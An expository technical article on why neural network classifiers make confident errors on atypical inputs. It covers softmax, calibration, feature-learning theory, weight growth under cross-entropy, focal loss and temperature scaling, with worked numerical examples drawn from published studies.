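# How neural networks fail on atypical inputs, and when one class takes all the probability

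## What a failed prediction can look like

A neural network classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Its developers train it by adjusting its internal weights until its outputs match the labels on a set of examples, rather than by writing rules for telling a car from a cat. This method works very well on inputs that resemble the examples, but less well on unusual ones. Researchers have known for years that a classifier can be wrong and highly confident at once. They know less about how it distributes probability among the classes in such cases. It may favor a class that the input happens to resemble, favor the same class for errors of every kind, or give probabilities that match the label frequencies in the training data.

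*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) gives the example of a car photographed from the front, with its wheels out of sight. A classifier can recognise a car by its headlights, wheels or windows, and most photographs show all three. In this one the wheels are missing, and a headlight can look a little like a cat's eye. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detects cars from such parts, with windows in the upper part of the image patch it covers and wheels in the lower part. A pattern that a trained network uses as evidence for a class is called a learned feature.

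The last layer of the network produces one raw score for each class, called a logit. Suppose there are only three classes, and an ordinary side view of a car gets logits of 6 for car, 1 for cat and 0 for boat. The softmax function turns these into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i and k is the number of classes. The network classifies the side view as a car with probability 0.991. The front view lacks the evidence from the wheels, and the headlights raise the cat score, so the logits might be 1 for car, 5 for cat and 0 for boat. The probabilities are then 0.976 for cat and 0.018 for car.

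Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and the exponential magnifies those differences. If the logit for cat is four higher than the logit for car, cat is about 55 times as probable. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) attributes many confident errors to this magnification, because small additions to the logits can change the output greatly and softmax seldom spreads probability evenly, even for inputs unlike anything in training.

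### What the error costs

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss. For one input, this is the negative natural logarithm of the true-class probability, which is the probability the network gives to the correct label. A true-class probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, while 0.1 gives 2.3 and 0.001 gives 6.9. If another class scores higher, the last two each count as one mistake in the accuracy figure, but the loss has no upper limit and rises by 2.3 each time the probability falls by a factor of ten. A single image at 0.001 adds as much to the total loss as nearly 700 images at 0.99. With ten classes, a network that ignored the image and gave every class a probability of 0.1 would have a loss of 2.3, so a network with a higher loss on an image has done worse than that.

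Training often fails to produce accurate probabilities, even though the expected loss is lowest when the outputs equal the true probabilities of the labels. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains that a large network soon classifies nearly all its training images correctly, and after that it can still lower the training loss by becoming more confident. In one of the paper's runs on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test loss rose.

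A network is calibrated if its confidence, meaning the largest probability in its output, matches how often it is right. For example, 80 of 100 predictions made at 0.8 should be correct. Guo and colleagues found that a deep network from 2017 had much higher confidence than accuracy, while LeNet, a small design from 1998, was close to calibrated on the same images. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a finding that vision transformers tend to be better calibrated than convolutional networks on data like their training data.

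Calibration is an average over many inputs, however, so it doesn't guarantee reliability on the front-facing car. A network can be perfectly calibrated and still misclassify every car without visible wheels, if those cars account for all 20 errors among those 100 predictions. In *Beyond Confidence*, Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023) found a milder version of this in practice, with predictions on atypical inputs being less accurate than predictions on typical inputs made with similar confidence.

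Temperature scaling, the usual fix, doesn't change the prediction either. It divides all logits by one number chosen on held-out data, and *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) describes it as standard and highly effective. Dividing the front view's logits by 2 lowers the probability of cat from 0.976 to 0.82 and raises that of car from 0.018 to 0.11, which reduces the loss from 4.0 to 2.2.

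### Four outputs for a failed input

"Low confidence" on an input can mean either that the network gives the correct class a low probability or that the largest probability it gives any class is low. On the front-facing car, the network has low confidence only in the first sense, because the correct class gets 0.018 and another class gets 0.976. If no class gets more than 0.2, the correct class can't either, but when the correct class gets a tiny probability, the largest probability can be almost anything.

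On standard test sets, the first sense often holds without the second. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that wrong predictions had a mean confidence of 86% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 80% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs. The correct class therefore received at most 20% on average in the CIFAR-10 errors. When the digit classifier was given random noise, its mean confidence was 91%. Still, a randomly chosen correct prediction on CIFAR-10 had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 93% of the time. Confidence is thus useful for ranking predictions by risk, but it is a poor substitute for the true-class probability.

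A low probability for the true class doesn't determine how the rest of the probability is spread. One possibility is a look-alike error, in which the network confidently predicts a wrong class whose features the input partly shares, so the wrong class varies with the input. For example, the network classifies a car with eye-like headlights as a cat, and might classify a van with a flat, pale side as a boat.

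Another kind of failure is a dominant class, which receives most of the predictions even though the inputs belong to many different classes. In this case the network also labels the van and the boat as cats, although neither looks like one. The dominant class need not be the majority class, the one with the most training examples. A single photograph is not enough to tell this failure from a look-alike error, because the output for the car (0.976 on cat) is the same in both cases.

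The output may also revert to the class frequencies in the training data. If 60% of the training images were cars, 30% cats and 10% boats, the network would output 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for any input it couldn't recognize. This is the optimal constant solution for cross-entropy, the single output with the lowest training loss for a network that ignores its input. It is easy to mistake for a dominant class because the predicted class is always car. However, car gets a probability of only 0.6 each time, while a dominant class in the strong sense would get something like 0.99.

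The last possibility is an even spread, with a third of the probability on each class. When the training classes are balanced, an even spread matches the training label frequencies, so only an experiment with unbalanced classes can distinguish the two. An even spread also doesn't always mean that the input is strange. Yuksekgonul and colleagues contrast a picture that is both a hog and a comic book, where low confidence reflects real ambiguity, with an origami hog, where it reflects a lack of similar training images.

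### One hundred images, three ways

Telling these failures apart requires looking at a batch of inputs. For example, three networks might do badly on the same 100 test images, ten from each of ten classes. The first assigns a probability of 0.99 to a wrong class for every image, and it predicts each of the ten classes equally often. The second assigns 0.99 to cat for every image. Both divide the remaining 0.01 evenly among the other nine classes. The third assigns 0.1 to each class for every image.

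| Output on each image | Average output over the batch | Mean confidence | Predicted classes | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 on a wrong class, evenly used | 0.1 on every class | 0.99 | 10 images in each | 6.8 |
| 0.99 on cat | 0.99 on cat, 0.001 on each other class | 0.99 | 100 images in cat | 6.1 |
| 0.1 on every class | 0.1 on every class | 0.1 | ten-way tie | 2.3 |

The network with scattered errors and the network with the even spread have the same average output, although their individual outputs are very different. Anyone who looked only at the average would conclude that both networks hedge. Mean confidence distinguishes these two networks, but it doesn't distinguish the network with scattered errors from the one that always answers cat, because it is 0.99 for both.

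The tally of predicted classes can also mislead on its own. When the probability is spread evenly, all ten classes tie, and a program that breaks ties by taking the first class on its list will assign all 100 images to that class. A small constant bias toward one class in the logits would have the same effect. The tally would then show one class predicted for every image, even though its probability was never more than slightly above 0.1. A test for a dominant class therefore needs both the confidence on each input and the tally of predicted classes.

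Combining the two into one number loses the distinction again. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of estimating a model's accuracy without labels. One of its measures uses entropy, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and 2.3 when ten classes share it evenly. The measure is the entropy of the average output minus the average entropy of the individual outputs. In the example above, it is 0 for both the network that always answers cat and the even spread. For the scattered errors it is 2.2, close to the maximum, although all of those answers are wrong.

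That batch is an artificial worst case, and such measures do well on real test sets. Deng and colleagues fitted accuracy to each measure across many altered and natural image sets. The fit (R², where 1 is perfect) averaged 0.86 for mean confidence, 0.91 for the entropy of the average output and 0.98 for the best measure that combined certainty with spread. An earlier paper, *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (Deng, Suh and colleagues, 2023), computed the entropy of the histogram itself for four image classifiers on artificially corrupted photographs. Its rank correlation with accuracy was above 0.95, so predictions tended to bunch together more as accuracy fell. They bunched in some classes, which is a weaker result than bunching in one, and an entropy score does not show how many classes are involved or which ones.

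A histogram of predictions also needs to be compared with the true class frequencies. If 90 of the 100 images really are cats, 90 predictions of cat don't indicate a failure. The relevant measure is the prediction bias, the gap between how often the network predicts a class and how often the class occurs. The 2025 comparison supports this, since measures based on spread alone tracked accuracy poorly once the researchers made the test classes unequal in size.

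### Why different causes give the same score

The shape of an output shows how a prediction failed but not why. Several quite different situations can push the probability of the recorded label close to zero, and the literature has separate names for them.

An atypical input belongs to its class but lacks features that most members have. The front-facing car is one example, and a penguin among birds is the textbook case. Saleh, Elgammal and Feldman (2016) stress in *The Role of Typicality in Object Classification* that atypicality comes in degrees. An atypical member need not lie near the border with another class. In their tests, the network VGG-16 misclassified 44% of ordinary-looking photographs and 78% of atypical ones. Yuksekgonul and colleagues define the atypicality of an input x as −maxᵧ log P(x | y), which is high when x would be improbable under every class y. This definition can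 miss look-alike errors, because a car that looked like an ordinary cat would be probable under the class cat and so count as typical.

Label noise means that labels are wrong or random given the input. For example, an annotator might label a clear side view of a car "cat". Penso describes label noise with a matrix whose entries give the probability that an item of true class i is labeled j. Penso gives the example of medical images, where physicians may disagree about the same scan.

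Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of inputs changes but the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same. For example, a classifier trained mostly on side views from car advertisements might be used at a toll gate, where the camera takes only front views, which were rare in training.

Concept shift, which many papers call concept drift, is a change in the rule that maps inputs to labels. According to *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), it can arise where classes are defined relative to a frame of reference. For example, a photograph of a car can belong to the class "recent model" one year and not five years later. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) describes concept shift as perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because the rule that changes is the one a supervised model is trained to estimate. The same paper lists label shift,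 in which the class frequencies change but the members of each class look as they did before.

Non-stationarity is change over time in the process that produces the data. Spam is the standard example, since senders keep rewriting their messages to get past the filter. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, treat non-stationarity as a cause of shift rather than another kind of shift, because it can change the inputs, the rule, or both. They also warn that authors use these terms inconsistently. One definition they collected for covariate shift actually describes a change in the rule.

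All of these can produce a probability of 0.001 and a loss of 6.9, because the loss on one input depends only on the network's output and the recorded label. It shows that the two disagree, but not which is wrong. With the front-facing car, the label is right but the image lacks a feature the network relies on, and at the toll gate the same error recurs with every car. With the misfiled side view, the network may be giving 0.99 to the correct class and a low probability to the recorded one. Under concept shift, the output was correct when the network learned it. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs other evidence, such as a second annotator's label, the date of the example, or the effect of further training. Training on more front views would teach the network to recognise the car, while training on more side views randomly labelled "cat" would teach it nothing about cats.

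## What mathematical analysis predicts when a learned feature is missing

Extra front views help a network recognise the front-facing car only if it learns headlights as a feature during training. Allen-Zhu and Li analysed why a network can fail to learn this feature even when the training set contains many images with headlights. Their theory explains how a network comes to lack a feature, but not why the resulting errors can be so confident. The mathematics relevant to that confidence concerns how the weights grow late in training.

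### A network that learns half the features

The simplest version of the theory has two classes and four features. Features v₁ and v₂ belong to class 1, and v₃ and v₄ belong to class 2. An input is a weighted sum of the features it shows, plus noise. The inputs of class 1 have these weights:

| Share of class 1 | v₁ | v₂ | Either v₃ or v₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
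| 10% | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Class 2 is defined the same way, with the roles of the two classes swapped. If class 1 is cars and class 2 is cats, v₁ might be wheels and v₂ headlights. The weight of 0.1 represents a faint feature of the other class, as when a headlight looks a little like a cat's eye.

Training starts from random weights, which by chance respond slightly more strongly to one of each class's two features, and the gap then widens. In the network that Allen-Zhu and Li analyse, the weight on a feature at first grows at a rate proportional to a power of its current size (the cube, in their main case). Under cubic growth, when a weight that starts at 0.11 reaches 1, one that starts at 0.10 has reached only 0.23. If both start ten times smaller, the second has reached only 0.024 when the first reaches 1.

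Suppose the network learns v₁ for class 1 and v₃ for class 2. It can now classify every input that shows both features of its class and half of those that show only one. Together these make up 90% of the training set, and they soon have little influence on the weights. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss on an example is proportional to 1 minus the true-class probability, so an example with a probability of 0.99 contributes about a hundredth as much as one with a probability near 0. Most of the cars in this group have visible headlights too, but the network already classifies them correctly by their wheels, so using the headlights as well would hardly lower the loss.

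The remaining 10% of the training set shows only v₂ or only v₄. There are too few of these examples for the network to learn the missing features, so it memorises each one by its noise, meaning accidental details of the image such as a particular patch of background. Training accuracy reaches 100%. A new photograph with only headlights has different noise, so the memorised details don't help, and test accuracy stays at 90%. Headlights appear in 90% of the training cars in this example, so rarity can't explain why the network doesn't use them.

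### The theorem and its check on photographs

The formal theorem covers a large number k of classes with two features each. Each input consists of k² patches, most of which contain little but noise, and all labels are correct. A share μ of the inputs clearly shows only one feature of its class. The model is a two-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors to every patch. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that gradient descent from random weights almost always produces a network with perfect training accuracy and a test error between 0.49μ and 0.51μ. In the four-feature example, μ is 0.2, so the error is about 10%.

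With different random initial weights, the network would have learned different features. An ensemble, which averages the outputs of several independently trained networks, therefore covers nearly all the features, and its error is at most 0.01μ. A single network can reach the same error through distillation, in which it learns to match the ensemble's outputs as well as the labels. For an image of a car with both car features and a faint v₃, the ensemble's scores for the two classes are in the ratio 2 to 0.1, while a network that hasn't learned v₃ gives scores in the ratio 2 to 0. The faint v₃ can mislead a single network, but it is useful in distillation because the network has to learn v₃ to reproduce the 0.1, even though it already classifies the image correctly.

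A network distilled from just one other network of the same design gains less. Each of the two has learned half of the features, and together they have about three quarters, so the error falls to at most 0.26μ.

The accompanying experiments on CIFAR-100 used ResNet-28-2, a 28-layer image network, with ten random starts:

| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single network, mean of ten | 76.4% |
| Ensemble of the ten | 81.1% |
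| One network distilled from the ensemble | 79.0% |
| One network distilled from a single network | 78.1% |
| Sum of ten networks, trained together as one | 73.2% |

The order of the first four rows agrees with the theory. The last row rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the ensemble does better just because it is bigger. The sizes of the effects agree less well. In the theorem, an ensemble removes about 98% of a single network's errors, but on CIFAR-100 it removed about a fifth of them. Distillation recovered a little over half of the ensemble's gain, while the theorem predicts nearly all of it. Features that a network misses because of its random starting weights can therefore account for only part of the errors on real photographs. Other errors may involve features that every network misses, or have nothing to do with missing features.

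Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether photographs contain several sets of evidence, each enough to identify the class. The first block of a trained network computes 32 channels of features, and they trained new upper layers on an eighth of these at a time. A single model's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 70.8%. An ensemble of eight such models, each using a different eighth, reached 78.8%, against 80.3% for eight models with all the channels. Much of the evidence for a class was therefore repeated across the channels. When they generated artificial data without this redundancy, from bell-shaped distributions, ensembles gave almost no benefit.

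### The probabilities behind the wrong label

The theorem counts wrong labels, while the shape of the output depends on the logits. In the four-feature example, let s be the logit that a learned feature at full strength gives its class, so that s measures the scale of the weights. The network has learned v₁ and v₃. A test input of class 1 shows only v₂, which the network doesn't use, together with v₃ at a weight of 0.1. Its logits are 0 for class 1 and 0.1s for class 2, and its true-class probability is

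p = 1 / (1 + exp(0.1s))

At s = 20, the true-class probability is 0.12. At s = 70, it is 0.0009, and the network makes a very confident look-alike error. An ordinary car with the same faint v₃ has logits of s and 0.1s. Its true-class probability is almost exactly 1 at either scale, so the network's performance on ordinary cars would not reveal the difference.

If the faint feature is instead v₄, which the network also hasn't learned, both logits are 0 and the output is close to a tie. The same missing feature can therefore produce a look-alike error or an even spread, depending on whether the input contains a trace of something the network uses as evidence for another class. With two classes, half of the ties would come out right by luck. In the theorem's setting, there are many classes and an input carries faint traces of several of them, so some wrong class will almost always score higher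 than the true one.

This calculation is linear, but the theorem uses a nonlinear network. An ordinary ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. The paper's smoothed version also shrinks positive values below a threshold. In the main case, a value at half the threshold contributes 1/32 as much as it would through an ordinary ReLU. The faint v₃ would therefore add much less than 0.1s until the weights had grown enough to raise its value above the threshold.

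The proof suggests that the errors the theorem predicts are not confident. On inputs that show one feature of their class, the logits of all wrong classes stay below a constant, however many classes there are, and no logit can be negative. For example, a logit of 1 for one class and 0 for 999 others gives a largest probability of about 0.003. The theorem establishes that the network gives the wrong label when a feature is missing. For the true class to have a far lower probability than another class, s must be larger, and the argument so far does not require s to be large.

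### Why confidence keeps growing

Cross-entropy training tends to increase the scale of the weights for as long as it runs. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved this for a two-class linear classifier, which computes a score w·x from the input x and the weight vector w and predicts the first class when the score is positive. The proof assumes that the training data is separable, meaning that some w classifies every training example correctly.

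Doubling such a w leaves every prediction the same but lowers the training loss, so no finite w has the lowest loss, and the weights grow without limit. They do so slowly, because the gradient shrinks as the fit improves. If the hardest training examples have a score of m in favor of the correct class, their gradient is roughly exp(−m). A quantity that grows at the rate exp(−m) grows like the natural logarithm of the number of steps t. The theorem makes this precise:

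w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 in favor of its correct class. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets. As t grows, the direction of w approaches that of ŵ, which separates the classes by the widest gap.

If ŵ misclassifies a test point, the model's prediction for that point gets steadily worse during training. For example, if a point belongs to the first class but has ŵ·x = −0.5, then, ignoring ρ(t), its logit at step t is −0.5 log t and its true-class probability is 1/(1 + √t). The table compares this point with one of the hardest training examples, whose score under ŵ is exactly 1.

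| Step | Misclassified test point: true-class probability | Loss | Hardest training example: true-class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 2.4 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.9999 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.999999 |

The predicted label of the test point is the same in every row, and only the scale of the weights changes.

Soudry and colleagues extend the result to any number of classes. Each class k has its own vector ŵₖ, and its logit grows like (ŵₖ·x) log t, so the class with the largest ŵₖ·x eventually takes nearly all the probability. That class depends on the input, so this growth makes the network more confident in its look-alike errors but doesn't by itself produce one dominant class across inputs. If all the ŵₖ·x are equal for an input, the classes stay near a tie, because growth in the weights only magnifies differences between logits that the features already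 provide.

The same authors trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without regularisation, that is, without any penalty on large weights, and continued long after it had fitted the training set:

| Epoch | Norm of last-layer weights | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 11.1% |
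| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Between epochs (passes through the training data) 50 and 4,000, the norm (length) of the weight vector doubled and the validation loss more than doubled, although the network made over a quarter fewer mistakes. If all of the validation loss came from misclassified images, the average loss per mistake would have risen from 4.2 to 13.3. Those figures are upper limits because correctly classified images also contribute to the loss, but a rise of this size is hard to explain unless the network became much more confident in its remaining mistakes. Experiments that follow individual test images through training are needed to tell whether the same images got worse throughout or a few extreme ones dominate the average.

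Soudry and colleagues conclude that developers should use the validation error to decide when to stop training and ignore a rising validation loss. That is reasonable advice for someone who needs only the label. But for someone who also uses the probability, for instance to decide which images a person should check, the network at epoch 4,000 would be worse than an earlier one on the images it misclassifies.

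The theorem has several conditions that large networks don't meet. It applies to a deep network only in special cases, such as when training changes a single layer and every ReLU has stopped switching between on and off. Adam, a widely used training method that adapts the step size for each weight, can converge to a different direction. A fixed penalty on large weights keeps them finite, so the growth eventually stops. Logarithmic growth is also very slow. If we ignore constants, the hardest training examples would need about 500 million steps to reach a logit of 20. The value s = 70 in the earlier calculation is plausible only if a learned feature gives a much larger logit than the hardest examples have. If that logit were five times as large as theirs, s would reach 70 after about 1.2 million steps.

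Allen-Zhu and Li need a nonlinear network to explain the missing feature, whereas Soudry and colleagues need a nearly linear one to calculate how confidence grows. Under the linear result, training on the four-feature example without noise leads to a classifier that gives v₁ and v₂ equal weight, because some training examples show only v₂ and the classifier must get them right by a margin. That classifier would classify the car without wheels correctly. The two results could plausibly be combined to describe a network that skips a feature and then becomes ever more certain of the wrong class, but neither proof covers this.

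### Stopping early and penalising large weights

If growing weights cause the excess confidence, stopping training sooner should reduce it. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. They study the same kind of linear classifier, but with random labels, so an input might belong to class 1 with probability 0.7. The model has more parameters than training examples, so it can fit every training label perfectly, including the unlikely ones, and the weights grow without limit as before.

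At the end of this process, the classifier gives every input a probability of 0 or 1. Where the correct value is 0.7, the squared error is 0.49 or 0.09, and more training can't reduce it. Wu and colleagues prove that the average squared error stays above a positive constant and that the expected loss on new data is infinite. If training stops at a well-chosen time, the probabilities approach the correct ones as the training set grows. For a broad class of these problems, early stopping also reduces the number of wrong labels. The number of examples it needs grows polynomially, while any classifier that fits all the training labels needs exponentially many to do as well.

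That last result seems to contradict the CIFAR-10 run, where the error kept falling until epoch 4,000. The labels may explain the difference. The proof assumes a constant amount of randomness in the labels, and fitting random labels does harm that fitting correct ones doesn't. CIFAR-10's labels are mostly correct, including the one for the atypical front-facing car. The proof therefore applies more directly to label noise than to atypical inputs, even though unlimited growth of the weights drives up confidence in both cases. The stopping time in the proof also depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so the result describes what the best possible stopping time would achieve.

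Wu and colleagues connect early stopping with a penalty on the squared size of the weights. If each stopping time is matched with a suitable penalty strength, the two methods give weight vectors whose lengths differ by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415 and whose directions differ by at most 45 degrees. Developers commonly use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step and is equivalent to such a penalty under plain gradient descent. Many networks in use therefore don't satisfy the assumption that weights grow without limit.

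Neither method is sure to supply the missing feature. In the worked example, holding s at 20 rather than 70 raises the true-class probability from 0.0009 to 0.12, but the network still predicts "cat". Allen-Zhu and Li note that their theorem on single networks still holds under weight decay, as long as the decay isn't too strong.

### Inputs far from all training data

Larger inputs, like longer training, can magnify the differences between logits. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number α makes a ReLU network assign nearly all the probability to one class. Their proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. As α grows, the scaled input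 moves along a ray from the origin and eventually stays in one region. From there on, the logits and the differences between them change linearly with α.

Suppose that along some ray the logits become 2α + 1 for cat and 1.5α + 3 for boat. At α = 1, boat leads with a probability of 0.82. The two tie at α = 4, and at α = 20 cat has a probability of 0.9997. The certainty comes from the slopes alone, so the winner can differ from the class that led near the training data. This requires only that no two classes have identical slopes in the region, which holds in practice unless the network's output is nearly constant there. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this, because it only increases the α at which the network reaches a given confidence.

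The theorem guarantees one winning class for each direction, but the winner can differ between directions, so strange inputs could still receive many different labels, each with high confidence. For one class to dominate, it would need to have the steepest slope in most of the directions that actual inputs take, and the proof doesn't imply that.

Photographs also can't be scaled up without limit, because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore measured how much scaling was needed in practice. They took images of uniform random noise and found the smallest scaling factor α at which a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The networks were trained with weight decay, so a modest penalty on the weights doesn't prevent the effect. When the researchers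 clipped the scaled images to valid pixel values, at least 98.7% of them still received a confidence above 95% on every data set. Networks can therefore be highly confident on meaningless images within the valid range, even though the theorem doesn't guarantee it there.

An atypical member of a class, such as a car without visible wheels, usually activates the learned features of that class less than a typical member does, which reduces the evidence for the class. If an input activates no learned features, the logits equal whatever constant the network adds to them. Experiments that gradually degrade inputs test whether the output reverts to a constant as features disappear. The theorem about ever larger inputs doesn't apply to either case.

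A network's behavior far from the training data also depends on its design. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, in which each logit is a sum of bump-shaped functions centred on the training examples. These functions fade with distance, so far from the data all logits approach 0 and the class probabilities become nearly equal. Hein and colleagues call finding a class of neural networks with a similar guarantee a very important open problem.

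Training ReLU networks to spread probability evenly on noise images, including noise altered to raise the confidence as much as possible, is a partial remedy. On CIFAR-10 this lowered the mean confidence on noise from 0.83 to 0.10, the lowest value possible with ten classes, without raising the test error. Noise multiplied by a large enough factor α still reached 99.9% confidence, but the median α required rose from 8 to 45. For real images from outside the training classes, the benefit depended on how closely they resembled the training data. Mean confidence on images of house numbers fell from 0.80 to 0.26. On CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much like those in CIFAR-10 but show other classes, it stayed at 0.76.

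## Training experiments that track features and confidence

In the long CIFAR-10 run by Soudry and colleagues, the validation loss rose while the number of errors fell, but the averages didn't show which images raised the loss. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) investigated this in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and tracked the average test loss separately for the images it classified correctly and those it misclassified.

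The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, started at 0.1 and dropped to 0.01 after epoch 150. The overall test loss then rose markedly. The average loss on correctly classified images kept falling, so the rise came only from the misclassified ones. Output entropy fell in both groups, which means the network's predictions became more confident whether they were right or wrong.

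### More errors or more certain errors

If e is the share of misclassified images, the test loss is

L = (1 − e) · L_right + e · L_wrong

The split is needed to tell whether the test loss rose because the network made more errors or because the average loss per error increased. Suppose that e is 0.05, L_right is 0.02 and L_wrong is 2.4, which gives a test loss of 0.14. If the number of errors doubled and L_wrong stayed the same, the loss would rise to 0.26. The loss would also rise to 0.26 if the number of errors stayed the same and L_wrong doubled to 4.8, which corresponds to a fall in the typical true-class probability on misclassified inputs from 0.09 to 0.008.

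However, the split doesn't follow individual images. An image leaves the misclassified group when the network learns to classify it correctly. If the images with the lowest loss leave first, the average loss of the rest rises even if the network's outputs on them don't change. This can't be the whole explanation, because each newly learned image lowers the overall test loss, and the overall loss rose.

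In the paper's final comparison, a ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy misclassified 4.95% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 4.35 percentage points. If the network was overconfident at every level of confidence, its mean confidence was 99.4%, so its mean confidence on the misclassified images was at least 88%. Neither confidence nor entropy shows which class won, so these results are compatible with both look-alike errors and a dominant class.

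Networks with other structures may behave differently. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) cites evidence that a network's structure affects calibration more than its size does.

### Focal loss

Mukhoti and colleagues attribute the growing certainty to growing weights, as the log t theorem would suggest. They replaced cross-entropy with focal loss, an existing loss function that gives less weight to images the network already classifies well:

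L = −(1 − p)^γ log p

Here p is the true-class probability and γ is a number the developer chooses, with γ = 0 giving ordinary cross-entropy. For the weights of the last layer, the gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

g(p, γ) = (1 − p)^γ − γ p (1 − p)^(γ−1) log p

With γ = 3, this factor takes the following values:

| True-class probability | Gradient relative to cross-entropy |
|---|---|
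| 0.001 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 1.29 |
| 0.25 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.004 |

Under focal loss, an image has almost no further influence on training once its correct class reaches a probability of 0.9, so there is little pressure to enlarge the weights to raise that probability to 0.99. In the experiments, the last layer's weights were at first larger under focal loss than under cross-entropy, but the order reversed between epochs 150 and 250. The loss on misclassified test images also rose much less with focal loss than with cross-entropy.

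The best version of focal loss used γ = 5 for training images with a true-class probability below 0.2 and γ = 3 for the rest. For ResNet-50, it reduced the calibration error from 4.35 to 1.55 points on CIFAR-10 and from 17.5 to 4.5 on CIFAR-100. The test error hardly changed on either data set. But on a sentiment task with short texts, the same schedule made the network underconfident and increased the calibration error from 7.4 to 9.2 points.

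Early stopping was a weaker alternative. When Mukhoti and colleagues stopped training the cross-entropy network at the point of best validation calibration, it was better calibrated but made significantly more errors.

### Temperature scaling

Suppose a network with two classes, car and cat, gives an atypical car logits of 0 for car and 7 for cat, and an ordinary car the reverse. Temperature scaling, which divides these logits by a number T, then has the following effect:

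| T | Atypical car: probability of car | Loss | Ordinary car: probability of car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0009 | 7.0 | 0.9991 |
| 2.4 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.27 | 1.3 | 0.73 |
| 70 | 0.48 | 0.7 | 0.52 |

At T = 2.4, the true-class probability of the atypical car is over 50 times higher than before, but the network still predicts "cat", as it would at any positive T. The prediction for the ordinary car also becomes less confident, which limits how large T should be.

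If 5% of the held-out images resemble the atypical car and the rest resemble the ordinary one, the loss is lowest at about T = 2.4, where confidence matches the accuracy of 95%. The true-class probability on every misclassified image is then 0.05, the overall error rate. This adjustment makes the network's confidence a more accurate estimate of its overall accuracy but adds no information about the atypical car.

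The ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 needed a similar temperature, 2.5, which lowered its calibration error from 4.35 to 1.35 points. Networks trained with focal loss mostly needed temperatures between 0.9 and 1.1, so their confidence needed little correction.

### Typicalness-aware training

*Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) adjusts training according to how unusual an image is, whereas focal loss depends on the probability the network currently gives the correct class. The method treats the logits as a vector whose direction determines the predicted class. A longer vector makes the prediction more confident.

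The method scores each training image by comparing the mean and variance of its features with those of 20,000 recent training images that the network classified correctly. An image counts as more typical the closer it is to its nearest match. One part of the loss replaces the length of the logit vector with a set value, from 10 for the most typical images in a batch to 100 for the least typical.

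For example, with two classes, suppose the direction favors the correct one by only 0.05. The true-class probability is 0.62 when the vector's length is 10 and 0.993 when it is 100. The network can therefore fit an atypical image while barely turning the vector toward its label, but it has to turn the vector much further for a typical one. The other part of the loss is ordinary cross-entropy, which has more weight for atypical images. After training, the confidence score uses only the direction.

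This score ranked correct predictions above wrong ones slightly better than softmax confidence did. When predictions were accepted from most to least confident, the error rate among those accepted, averaged over all cutoffs, fell from 10.0% to 9.1% for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it fell from 7.3% to 6.5%. Accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point in both cases.

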